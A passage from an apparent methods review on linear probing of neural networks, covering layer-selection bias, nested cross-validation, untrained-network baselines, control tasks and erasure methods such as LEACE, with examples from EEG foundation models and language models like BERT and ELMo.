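The inflated validation score causes another problem when researchers also use it to decide whether a feature is encoded. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* uses the same score for this decision and for selecting the peak layer. With a threshold of 0.04, an excess of 0.02 doesn't matter for a feature with an R² of 0.8, but it could push a weak feature above the threshold on a small dataset.

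Using the validation score to choose which features to study further is harmless if the later results come from fresh data. But the audit also reports the validation pass rate, 89.6%, as a finding, which is a problem. The test pass rate would be a better headline number, and the audit already records which features meet the threshold and control margins on the test data.

Controls need the same search over layers as the real property. In the earlier example, a worthless feature on TUSL had a clipped score that averaged 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.024. If the errors at different layers correlate at 0.9, taking the best of 12 layers raises that average to about 0.052. A control scored only at the feature's best layer would still average 0.04. The worthless feature would then score 0.012 higher than its control on average, which is enough to pass the audit's margin of 0.01. Scoring each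 control at its own best layer removes this advantage, but the audit's protocol doesn't specify whether this is done.

Deeper networks have more chances to produce a lucky score. With errors of 0.02 and no real differences between layers, the best of 48 layers beats the best of 12 by 0.012 on average if the errors are independent, and by 0.004 if they correlate at 0.9. Neighbouring layers of a deep network are often very similar, which reduces this advantage. Choosing the layer on validation data and reporting its test score removes the advantage.

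A bias can distort a comparison even if every method has it. Cawley and Talbot tested this with a popular shortcut, which tunes each method on the first five splits of a dataset and reuses the median settings on all the other splits. On five of 13 datasets, the shortcut favoured kernel ridge regression significantly more than a rival classifier. The shortcut helps a method most when its tuning is unreliable, because taking a median hides that.

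### The same people on both sides of a split

A probe can score well by identifying people whose recordings are in more than one data split. For a property that is constant for each person, such as age, its R² could be close to 1 even if it fails completely on anyone new. Near-duplicates, such as overlapping windows or reworded copies of a sentence, cause the same problem. This leakage could also change which layer scores best, since it raises scores most at the layers where identity is easiest to read.

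A grouped split fixes this by keeping all the rows from one person, or one family of near-duplicates, in the same set. Di Cicco avoided the problem by using only the first attempt at each programming task, so no task could appear in both the training and test sets.

Having the same people in both sets is sometimes appropriate. For example, a device that its owner first calibrates should be tested on new recordings from that owner. Jeon and colleagues tested on both new and familiar people in BCI IV 2a, where chance accuracy is 0.25. Testing on familiar people instead of new ones changed the accuracy at the chosen layer by −0.003 to +0.044, depending on the network. The split should match the claim, so a claim about new patients needs new patients in the test set.

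Grouping reduces the number of independent units, sometimes to a handful, and the error bars should reflect that. The EEG audit resamples individual rows when it computes uncertainty. Its sleep test set has 8,700 30-second rows from 435 sequences of 20. If errors within a sequence correlate at 0.2, those rows carry about as much information as 1,800 independent ones, and the interval should be 2.2 times as wide. If sequences from the same person are also correlated, it should be wider still.

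Leakage can also happen before anyone fits a probe. Most of the networks that Jeon and colleagues tested were pretrained on data from the same hospital collection as TUSL, so their pretraining may have included TUSL's test recordings. The comparison of selection rules therefore uses three other datasets.

### Repeated use of one test set

A researcher who tries 20 versions of a pipeline on one test set and keeps the best is choosing among 20 candidates, even if the attempts are months apart. *Validation strategies for target prediction methods*, a paper on predicting the protein targets of drugs, warns that repeated tuning on a single split can fit a model to the quirks of its test data. It recommends evaluating the final model on external data.

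While developing their network, Jeon and colleagues kept or dropped design changes according to probe scores on Lee2019. They dropped one component when the score fell to 0.509, compared with 0.599 for the raw signal, and kept a later one that raised it to 0.715. They therefore warn readers about the network's results on that dataset. It ranked first among the six networks there, but repeated testing probably doesn't fully explain this, because the network also ranked first at detecting a brain response called the P300, a task they added later.

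In the two-stage search described earlier, Carmichael reports the same seven-seed average that was used to choose the layer. Every seed is scored on the same text, so if that text happens to favour one layer, it will do so under all seven. Carmichael also reports a check on a separate test split, which deals with this problem directly.

### Nested cross-validation

With enough data, three separate sets are the simplest protection. For smaller datasets, nested cross-validation, introduced earlier as a way to choose λ, can choose the layer as well:

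1. Divide the data into outer folds, keeping groups together, and set one fold aside.
2. Divide the remaining rows into inner folds. Use them to compute a cross-validated score for every combination of layer and penalty.
3. Choose the best combination and refit its probe on all the rows outside the outer fold.
4. Score this probe once on the outer fold.
5. Repeat for the other outer folds and combine the results.

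Every choice that depends on the data, including any choice of pooling rule or input features, has to be made inside the outer loop. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* identifies this procedure, now called nested cross-validation, with what Stone had earlier called the "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice".

A common shortcut is to choose the layer once on the whole dataset and then cross-validate a probe at that layer. Cawley and Talbot tested the equivalent shortcut for kernel ridge regression, with just two settings to choose. It gave a lower error than nested cross-validation on all 13 datasets. The gap was largest on a breast-cancer dataset, where the shortcut gave an error of 26.3% and nested cross-validation gave 27.5%.

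On the signal-free data of Varma and Simon, nested cross-validation gave an average error of 54.2%, much closer to the true 50% than the original 37.8%. They attribute the remaining difference to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but a classifier's true error on such data is 50% regardless of training size. A likelier cause is that leaving out one sample leaves 19 in its own class and 20 in the other. The average of its own class is then slightly noisier, so the sample tends to lie further from it. Larger outer folds with balanced classes would avoid this. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found no departure from chance at any sample size with either nested cross-validation or a separate test set.

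The main drawback of nested cross-validation is the computation it requires. Di Cicco compared eight layers and five penalties with five inner folds, which takes 200 fits plus a final refit. Repeating this for 50 outer splits takes 10,050 fits, compared with 201 for a single search. For ridge regression, the leave-one-out shortcut makes the inner loop much faster.

The result is also limited because it describes the whole fitting procedure, which now includes the choice of layer, rather than any single probe. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for least squares, even ordinary cross-validation estimates the average error over many possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the particular model a researcher has fitted. Researchers still need new data to measure how well one finished probe works.

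Error bars from cross-validation can also be too narrow. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 rows and 1,000 features, standard 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time and had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 90% coverage. The usual formula treats the errors as independent, but they aren't, because each row is used for both training and testing. Bates and colleagues also call their remedy "nested cross-validation", but it corrects the width of the interval and does not choose settings.

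Di Cicco's interval of ±0.008 around an AUC of 0.881 is also too narrow for new tasks, because all 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks. With 178 successes and 266 failures, the standard error of such an AUC is about 0.017, so the interval should be closer to ±0.03.

### Fixing the layer in advance

A researcher who picks the layer before seeing any scores avoids selection bias, because there is only one candidate. The choice can be based on an earlier study, a different dataset, or a rule such as using the layer at 60% of the network's depth. The researcher can then use all the labelled data outside the test set to fit the probe and choose its penalty.

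A fixed layer may be a poor choice. This hardly matters when nearby layers give similar accuracy, but if a property is readable mainly in the first two layers, a probe at 60% depth could miss most of the signal. A low score at a fixed layer is therefore weak evidence that the network does not encode the property. Fixing the layer works best for comparing networks or training methods, where a consistent measurement matters more than the highest possible score.

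### Corrections for the winner

When there is no untouched test set, for example because a reader has only a published curve, a confidence interval can still allow for the inflation in the best layer's score, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The simplest such interval uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. With 12 layers and a 95% interval, each layer gets an error rate of 0.05/12, so the interval extends 2.87 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96.

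The Bonferroni correction is too cautious when the layers share most of their errors. If the researcher knows the joint distribution of the errors, the interval can be narrower. Scoring all the layers on the same bootstrap samples gives an estimate of that distribution. For a winning R² of 0.70 on 86 independent rows:

| Method | Standard errors on each side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.96 | ±0.11 |
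| Bonferroni, 12 layers | 2.87 | ±0.16 |
| Joint distribution, correlation 0.95 | about 2.3 | ±0.12 |

Both corrections assume the worst case, in which all the layers tie. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes a "zoom correction" that adapts to the data. It allots almost none of the permitted error to layers that are clearly worse than the top-scoring one, and its interval approaches the ordinary one when a single layer is far ahead. The interval extends further below the top score than above it, or equally far in both directions when the top scores are close. The method can also produce a set of layers that probably contains the true best one.

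A simple version of the method starts with the worst layer and drops a layer from the correction if its score is more than four interval half-widths below the winner's, recomputing the half-width each time. On the 12-layer example curve with 86 rows, it drops no layers and gives the Bonferroni interval. With 9,360 independent rows, it drops layers 1 to 4 and layer 12, and the lower half of the interval shrinks from 2.87 to 2.71 standard errors. The gain is small because seven layers remain in the correction.

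Other methods compute the interval conditional on which candidate won. Zrnic and Fithian note that these intervals are often very wide when several candidates have similar scores, and can have infinite expected length. Neighbouring layers nearly always score similarly, so the conditional approach works poorly for layer curves. A hybrid method reduces the problem but needs normally distributed errors with a known or estimable covariance.

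These corrections account only for the choices the researcher reports. If the researcher also tried three pooling rules at each of 12 layers, the correction must cover 36 candidates instead of 12. No correction can fix a data split that leaks. An untouched test set accounts for every earlier choice, including unrecorded ones, so it is better whenever there are enough people or documents to set some aside.

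## Does a high score show that training put the property there?

A high score on new data shows that a weighted sum of the activations predicts the property, but it doesn't by itself show that training put the property there. Training is one possible explanation, but there are at least five others, and each needs its own control.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe fitted noise | Shuffled or random targets |
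| The probe memorised answers | A control task with arbitrary answers |
| The architecture makes the property readable with almost any weights | An untrained twin: the same network with random weights |
| The property is easy to compute from the input | A probe on raw or hand-made features |
| The probe reads something that correlates with the property | A test on whole groups that the probe was not fitted to |

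### Why shuffled targets rule out only chance

For this control, the researcher shuffles the property's values among the training rows, then fits and scores the probe again. Shuffling and random normal targets both break the link between activation and property, but only shuffling keeps the property's distribution, including its extreme values.

If the real probe scores far above the shuffled ones, the activations and the property are related. But shuffling destroys that relation whatever its cause, so the control cannot distinguish a relation that training created from one that a random network would also have.

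A linear probe can score highly on an untrained layer, as the toy network from the first section shows. Its input x is −2, −1, 1 or 2, and a linear probe on x cannot predict |x| at all. Suppose the first layer has ten ReLU units with random weights, so that unit j outputs max(0, wⱼx). If one weight is 0.7 and another is −0.3, then |x| equals the first unit's output divided by 0.7 plus the second unit's output divided by 0.3. A probe on this layer can recover |x| whenever the layer has at least one positive and one negative weight, and the chance that ten random weights all have the same sign is only 1 in 512. The probe therefore almost always gets an R² of 1, compared with about 0 when the targets are shuffled.

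Even a method with no neural network can pass a shuffled-label test. Jeon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise eight emotions from EEG band power, the log power in five frequency bands at each electrode. It reached a macro-F1 (a score that weights all classes equally) of 0.168 to 0.220. They shuffled the training labels 500 times for each of three data splits. The shuffled scores averaged about 0.118, and none reached the score from the real labels. Band power therefore carries some information about emotion without any pretraining.

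Shuffling labels row by row can also underestimate how well a probe can score by chance. Suppose the property is age and the training set has 500 recordings from each of 20 people. A probe trained on the real labels has only 20 independent ages to fit, so it can easily find a chance pattern. The shuffled data look like 10,000 independent cases, which makes such a pattern harder to find. Shuffling ages between people, so that all of a person's recordings share one age, gives a fairer comparison.

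### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with many weights may learn the answers itself instead of reading them from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) built a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers, for which of 45 parts of speech each word had. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label, drawn in proportion to how common each part of speech is, and used that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

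On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its extra 0.1 points of accuracy are poor evidence about ELMo, since this probe can memorise nearly anything. Linear probes also memorise a lot, but restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 lowered its control accuracy to 64.0% and reduced its part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.2 points.

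Measuring selectivity can change which layer looks best. The table shows the linear probe's results for ELMo's two layers and for an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Activations | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

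Probes on layer 1 have the highest accuracy, but probes on layer 2 have the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 probes get some of their accuracy from word identity, which is harder to recover from layer 2. That seems plausible, but a layer can gain selectivity just by losing information about word identity, without representing parts of speech any better. Selectivity is therefore more useful for choosing a probe than for choosing a layer.

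Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best model for such a task is a pure memoriser that guesses the most common label for unfamiliar words. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose instead to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Memorising thousands of arbitrary labels takes many bits, so this measure penalises memorisation without requiring researchers to tune the probe's size.

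Memorisation is a smaller worry for the EEG audit's probes. Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words appear in the training and evaluation data, but the audit never puts the same person in both.

### Random networks as a null hypothesis

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions with the standard analysis of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should run a similar check on neural networks by applying the whole analysis to networks with random weights. If B random networks give B scores, the p-value is

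p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

The paper compares the language model BERT with 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews scored above chance at every pretrained layer, but at no layer did they score significantly higher than probes on the random copies. At the usual threshold of 0.05, this means that at least five of the 100 copies matched or beat the pretrained network at each layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers scored significantly higher than the random copies.

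The sentiment result is not very surprising. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so averaging over a text roughly preserves which words it contains, and words such as "awful" and "wonderful" reveal a good deal about sentiment. The probes also had only 1,000 sentences, and the pretrained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger test might well find a difference there.

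An untrained twin can also match a trained network's score because its probe relies more on word identity. Probes on ELMo's second layer and on the untrained layer had nearly equal accuracy, 96.6% and 96.3%, but selectivity was almost 11 points higher on the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the trained layer relied much less on word identity. A tie in accuracy is therefore no evidence of learning, but the network may still have learned something.

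Researchers also have to decide which weights to randomise. The untrained layer in the ELMo experiment received trained word vectors, so that comparison tests only what the recurrent layers add. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies a similar control to Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for the coordinates of places. It keeps the trained word vectors of the small model Pythia-160m and randomises the other layers. R² was still about 0.38 at the last layer, though the pretrained model did better. Some of that 0.38 may come from the training of the word vectors.

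*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), which studies how models represent who did what to whom, uses a stricter baseline. The researchers leave the transformer layers random but train the word vectors and the output layer on the task itself. Only a score above this baseline counts as evidence that the property emerged from pretraining.

One null on the salmon paper's list, randomly rotating the activations, doesn't work for ridge probes. Rotating the probe's weights to match leaves their total squared size unchanged, so the predictions and the score stay exactly the same unless the researcher standardises the coordinates after the rotation.

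### Six EEG networks and their twins

Jeon and colleagues also used their six EEG networks and the untrained twins to classify sleep stages and emotions. The table shows average test scores over three seeds, at layers chosen on validation data.

| Network | Sleep stage: pretrained | Sleep stage: untrained | Emotion: pretrained | Emotion: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.596 | 0.461 | 0.165 | 0.139 |
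| LaBraM | 0.527 | 0.479 | 0.168 | 0.136 |
| EEGPT | 0.552 | 0.584 | 0.151 | 0.154 |
| LUNA | 0.568 | 0.593 | 0.165 | 0.174 |
| LuMamba | 0.565 | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.167 |
| Their own network | 0.366 | 0.360 | 0.147 | 0.142 |
| Band power, no network | 0.511–0.520 | – | 0.177–0.190 | – |

The sleep scores are balanced accuracy over five stages (chance is 0.20), and the emotion scores are macro-F1 over eight classes (chance is about 0.125). For three of the six networks, the untrained twin matched or beat the pretrained network on both sleep and emotion. But pretraining raised CBraMod's sleep score by 0.135, and it raised five of the six networks' scores at detecting the P300 brain response by between 0.032 and 0.065.

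A single untrained twin is a noisy baseline because scores vary between random networks. On three other datasets, the scores of two random initialisations of the same network differed by 0.030 on average, and in one case by 0.115. If the variation is roughly normal, one random network's score has a standard deviation of about 0.027, and an average of three has a standard error of about 0.015. The untrained twins led by 0.024 to 0.035 on sleep, which is therefore only weak evidence that random weights are better. CBraMod's gain is far too large to be explained by this variation. Detecting a gain of 0.03 at two standard errors takes about four twins, and detecting a gain of 0.01 takes about 30.

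Random weights probably work so well on EEG because a random filter lets some frequencies through more than others. If the filtered signal is roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, a ReLU turns it into values that average about 0.40s. After mean pooling, each unit's value is therefore proportional to the signal's amplitude at the frequencies its filter lets through. Sleep stages differ strongly in these amplitudes. The networks use more complicated layers, but many nonlinear functions would have a similar effect.

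Architecture can also create a peak. In Jeon and colleagues' own network, an early layer scored 0.202 higher than the output layer at recognising imagined movements. The difference was 0.183 in the untrained twin, so nearly all of this peak came from the design of the early layers. A layer curve is therefore much more informative when shown with the twin's curve. Suppose the pretrained network scores 0.70 at layer 2 and 0.66 at layer 8, and the twin scores 0.68 and 0.40. The pretrained network's peak is at layer 2, but training added only 0.02 there, compared with 0.26 at layer 8.

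Giving the probe fewer labelled examples sometimes reveals a benefit of training the network. Hewitt and Liang report that in an earlier study by Zhang and Bowman, trained language networks clearly beat untrained ones only when the probe had less training data. Jeon and colleagues trained probes on 10% of their labels and found no consistent advantage for pretraining.

### When normalisation picks the winner

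Some researchers have reported that untrained image networks match trained ones at predicting activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Leutenegger, who reported one such result, later traced it to a choice made before the comparison.

For every pair of images, the original analysis measured how different the network's two activation vectors were and how different the two patterns of brain response were, using one minus the correlation for both. It then checked whether the two sets of differences agreed. In a dataset with eight people, the trained network scored 0.012 higher than the untrained one when each voxel's responses were centred and scaled within each scanning session, which is the standard normalisation. Without that step, the untrained network scored 0.116 higher. Both results held in all eight people.

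Without normalisation, every brain pattern contains the same large average profile, so the correlation between two patterns mostly reflects how strongly the brain responded to each image. Differences in overall response strength also dominated similarities in the untrained network more than in the trained one. When Leutenegger removed this component from both sides, the untrained network went from leading the trained network by 0.116 to trailing it by 0.009.

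With ridge regression, the trained network scored higher in both datasets that Leutenegger tested. The average profile is one constant per voxel, which the regression's constant term absorbs. A ridge probe with centred inputs is also unaffected by such constants, because centring removes any constant added to an activation coordinate.

Other choices can still favour one network, such as using the same λ for both when trained and random activations differ in scale. A fair comparison uses the same pooling, standardisation and search for both networks, but selects the best λ and layer for each. "Untrained" can also mean two things, because researchers can leave some networks' running averages at their defaults or calibrate them on data. In one person, that choice changed the similarity score by 0.047 but the ridge score by only 0.002.

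### Properties that are easy to read from the input

Probing an untrained network with the same architecture tests whether training helped, while probing simple input features tests whether the network was needed. For emotion, one such feature, band power, beat all six pretrained networks. For imagined movement, with training and test recordings from the same people, band power scored about 0.515, while the best of five networks scored 0.370.

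On sleep, five of the six pretrained networks beat band power, but three of those five scored lower than their untrained twins. Beating band power therefore doesn't by itself show that pretraining helped, so researchers need both controls.

Leutenegger found a similar result for V1. A ridge model with 32 numbers per image, describing brightness and contrast on a 4 × 4 grid, predicted V1 responses with a correlation of 0.106. The best network condition reached 0.086 with 512 numbers. In the eight-person dataset, the simple features scored 0.417, the trained network 0.395 and the untrained one 0.342.

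The raw input can be too weak a baseline. For example, flipping the sign of an EEG recording leaves its power unchanged. If a recording and its sign-flipped copy are about equally likely, no single sample correlates with power, and a linear probe on the waveform scores about zero. The toy example has the same problem with x and |x|. For such properties, a random network or a set of hand-made features is a much better baseline.

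When simple input features score higher than the network's activations, the information was in the input and the network made it harder for a linear probe to recover. A nonlinear probe might still recover it, so Jeon and colleagues tried a small neural network as the probe on three datasets. It improved the output layer's score over the linear probe's by more than three points in at most one of 18 cases.

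### Countries or coordinates?

A probe can also succeed by reading a different property. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this worry about their own probes for the latitude and longitude of places. Suppose a language model has a separate yes-or-no feature for each country and no representation of where the countries are. A linear probe can still compute

latitude ≈ Σ (latitude of country c) × (1 if the place is in c, otherwise 0)

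If a model encodes only which country each place is in, a probe can still score well on a world map by putting each place at the centre of its country. The probe would have learned where those countries are from its training labels.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark removed one country at a time from the probe's training data and tested the probe on that country. If the model had only separate country features, the missing country's feature would never vary in the probe's training data. Ridge regression gives such a direction a weight of exactly zero, so the probe could not locate the country.

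They scored the result by proximity error, the share of all places whose predictions land closer to the true location than the prediction for the place itself. Zero is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. They ran similar tests for US states, New York boroughs and periods of time. For the language model Llama-2-70b, the errors were:

| Dataset | Group left out | Group included in training | Group left out of training |
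|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

For countries, the error more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5, so separate country features can't be the whole explanation. The probe tended to place a missing country in the right direction relative to other places but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents space and that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into degrees.

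They also note that broader features could explain the result. Suppose a probe could recover only the region a place was in, and that region contained a share p of the dataset. By chance, about half of the region's places would land closer to the target, giving an error of roughly p/2. An error of 0.164 therefore corresponds to a region containing about a third of all places, so features for continents or languages might be enough. The results for time are more convincing, since leaving out a whole century hardly changed the error.

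Another version of the test leaves out one type of thing, such as all natural landmarks, to check whether the probe combines separate latitude directions for types such as cities and lakes. For places worldwide, the error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. For songs, films and books, it rose from 0.159 to 0.271, but the order of the predictions stayed largely correct. This suggests that the probe dated the missing type as a whole too early or too late.

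If researchers know which correlated property a probe might rely on, they can shuffle the labels within groups that share that property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether copying them into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often at earlier positions, so a probe could score well by using position alone. The control shuffles labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. For EEG, shuffling labels within each person would similarly test whether a probe uses more than stable differences between people.

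### The missing twin in the EEG audit

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* does not use untrained networks. Its encoding test compares each feature with shuffled and random normal targets, and it uses random features only as a baseline for a later classifier. All 63 features it tests are calculated from the EEG signal itself, so a probe might also be able to read them from an untrained network.

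The audit concludes that networks pretrained on raw EEG "recover" most of these features. Its evidence shows that most of the features are linearly readable, but not that pretraining made them so. The highest-scoring features describe power in different frequency bands, and random filters probably make those readable too. Features that depend on timing between channels might be harder to read from a random network, so they would be a more interesting test.

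In Jeon and colleagues' evaluation, probes on CBraMod and LaBraM, two of the networks in the audit, predicted sleep stages and emotions better than probes on their untrained counterparts. This gives some reason to expect a benefit from pretraining, but a network can improve at these tasks without making band power or signal complexity any easier to read.

Fine-tuning is another possible source of the features. The audit's main text describes the networks as fine-tuned checkpoints, but according to its appendix, fine-tuning changed only the output layer. If so, the clinical labels cannot have affected the probe scores, and comparing each network with an untrained twin would isolate the effect of pretraining. The audit took one to two days on a single GPU, so adding several twins per network would be feasible.

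## Does the network use what the probe can read?

A probe's score does not depend on what later layers do with the activations, so a perfectly readable property can still have no effect on the network's output.

In the toy network from the first section, the first layer computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the output is their sum, |x|. A linear probe can read x from the first layer as a − b, but the sign of x makes no difference to the output.

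A property can also be readable because it correlates with one the network uses. If a network detects seizures by the amplitude of the recording, a probe will score well on every feature that rises and falls with amplitude, whether or not the network uses that feature.

### Properties that the training task does not need

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) explains that a probe's score doesn't show whether the network uses a property, because the probe is trained separately from the network. The score doesn't depend on the network's own predictions, so it establishes only a correlation between the activations and the property. How easily a probe can read a property may still hint at whether the network uses it. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which networks' predictions were more consistent with properties that were easier to extract.

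Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties they do not need for their task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. A comparison set of the same size had mixed tenses. They probed both networks for the tense of new sentences, using a small neural network as the probe. For one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% when the network had been trained only on the past tense and 82.9% when it had been trained on mixed tenses, compared with 50% for guessing.

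Much of this accuracy came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the word vectors started from random values, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, both still above chance.

They also built an artificial task in which a network compares the first letters of two strings of a's and b's. They inserted the letter c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but probes detected it well above chance, and more accurately in larger networks. This fits the results for untrained networks in the previous section. A network passes on much of its input by default, and training does little to remove irrelevant information unless the network's capacity is limited.

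### Erasure step by step

To test for use, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. Erasure removes the directions that linearly predict the property:

1. Run the network on the training data, save the activations h at one layer, and compute their mean μ.
2. Compute the covariance between each activation coordinate and each dimension of the property. This gives a matrix C with one column per dimension.
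3. Find perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of C, and make them the columns of a matrix U. A property with six dimensions gives at most six of these directions.
4. For each new input, run the network up to the chosen layer and replace h with h′ = h − UUᵀ(h − μ).
5. Run the remaining layers with their usual weights and measure how far the task score drops.

On the training data, h′ has zero covariance with the property, so ridge regression gives every coordinate a weight of exactly zero, whatever the penalty.

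In the toy network, the covariances of a and b with x are 1.25 and −1.25. Erasing x leaves each unit equal to |x|/2. Their sum is still |x|, so the output does not change. Both units have a covariance of 0.125 with |x|. Erasing |x| leaves a′ = 0.75 + x/2 and b′ = 0.75 − x/2, which sum to 1.5, so the output becomes constant. Both results are correct, because the network uses |x| but not the sign of x.

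The example also shows two weaknesses of the method. For x = 2, b′ is −0.25, a value that no ReLU can output. And the erased activations still determine |x|, because a′ − b′ = x. If this network had another nonlinear layer, that layer could compute |x| again.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test which properties the language model BERT needs to predict words. They removed each property with an older method that repeatedly trains a linear classifier for the property and projects out the directions the classifier uses, until a new classifier does hardly better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

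The table shows results for BERT's final layer, which has 768 dimensions. BERT's input included the word it was predicting, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
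| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can easily read phrase boundaries from BERT, but when Elazar and colleagues erased this information, word prediction improved slightly and the probabilities BERT gave to other words hardly changed. When they masked the words, so that BERT had to infer them from context, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for erasing random directions. The information therefore has at most a small effect at this layer.

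Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance. This is weak evidence, because with only six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. But the phrase-boundary result alone shows that high probe accuracy does not imply that the network uses the property.

The results for grammatical relations are hard to interpret because the method removed 738 of 768 dimensions. Removing random directions cut accuracy to 12.3%, so the method's drop to 7.1% is poor evidence that the network uses these relations.

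A second control tests whether erasure removed more than the property. The researchers gave BERT the correct label for each word alongside the erased activation, then retrained the layer that predicts words. Accuracy recovered to between 92.7% and 97.3% for five of the properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so some of that damage came from losing something other than the labels. These figures somewhat overstate the recovery, because adding labels and retraining improved accuracy by three or four points even without erasure.

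### LEACE and the simpler projection

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived a formula that erases a property in one step with the smallest possible change to the activations. For properties with separate classes, they proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant prediction exactly when every class has the same mean activation, or equivalently, when activations and classes have zero covariance. The proof covers the usual convex losses. For continuous properties, the guarantee applies to least-squares regression. The simple projection in the steps above also achieves zero covariance, but it can change the activations more than LEACE does.

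The formula is

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

W whitens the activations by rescaling and mixing the coordinates until they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P projects onto the directions spanned by WC, and W⁺ reverses the whitening.

Belrose and colleagues give an example with two coordinates. The first is s and the second is s + z, where z is the property, and s and z are independently +1 or −1. Only the second coordinate covaries with z. The simple projection sets this coordinate to zero, while LEACE sets it to s, the best guess of its value from the first coordinate. Both erase z completely, but the mean squared change is 2 for the projection and 1 for LEACE. If later layers get s from the second coordinate, the simple projection also removes the s they use, and a researcher would wrongly attribute the resulting damage to the loss of z.

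The difference between LEACE and the simple projection can be large in practice. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at the input to every layer of seven language models. LLaMA-7B's error was 0.69 bits per byte of text both before erasure and after removing random directions. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with the simple projection. Predicting each token from its overall frequency alone would give 2.90. Across the seven models, the increase under the simple projection was 1.2 to 2.5 times the increase under LEACE. Their version of the projection did not preserve the mean activation, which may explain part of the gap. They conclude that using only the simple projection would have exaggerated how much the models depend on part of speech.

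Even perfect linear erasure can leave signal in the ranking of scores. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have the same mean in both groups and still be informative about group membership, as measured by AUC. Suppose every member of group A scores 0, while three-quarters of group B score 1 and the rest score −3. Both means are 0, but a random member of B scores higher than a random member of A 75% of the time.

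The same paper describes a variant called SPLINCE, which also preserves the covariance between the activations and the task's labels. That helps if the aim is to remove a protected attribute and keep the task score high. In a test of whether the network uses a property, it would probably hide part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

### The EEG audit's test for use

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* applies erasure to all 847 units that passed its encoding test, where a unit is one feature in one network on one task. It erases each feature at its peak layer and measures the drop in AUC or macro-F1 on the test data. The paper calls its method "LEACE-style", but it uses the simple projection, with the mean preserved, and never estimates the activations' own covariance. The simple projection agrees with LEACE if the activations are already close to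 white.

The audit calls a feature "representation-causal" if it meets four conditions:

- The feature passed the encoding test on the validation data.
- The lower end of the 95% bootstrap interval for the drop is above zero.
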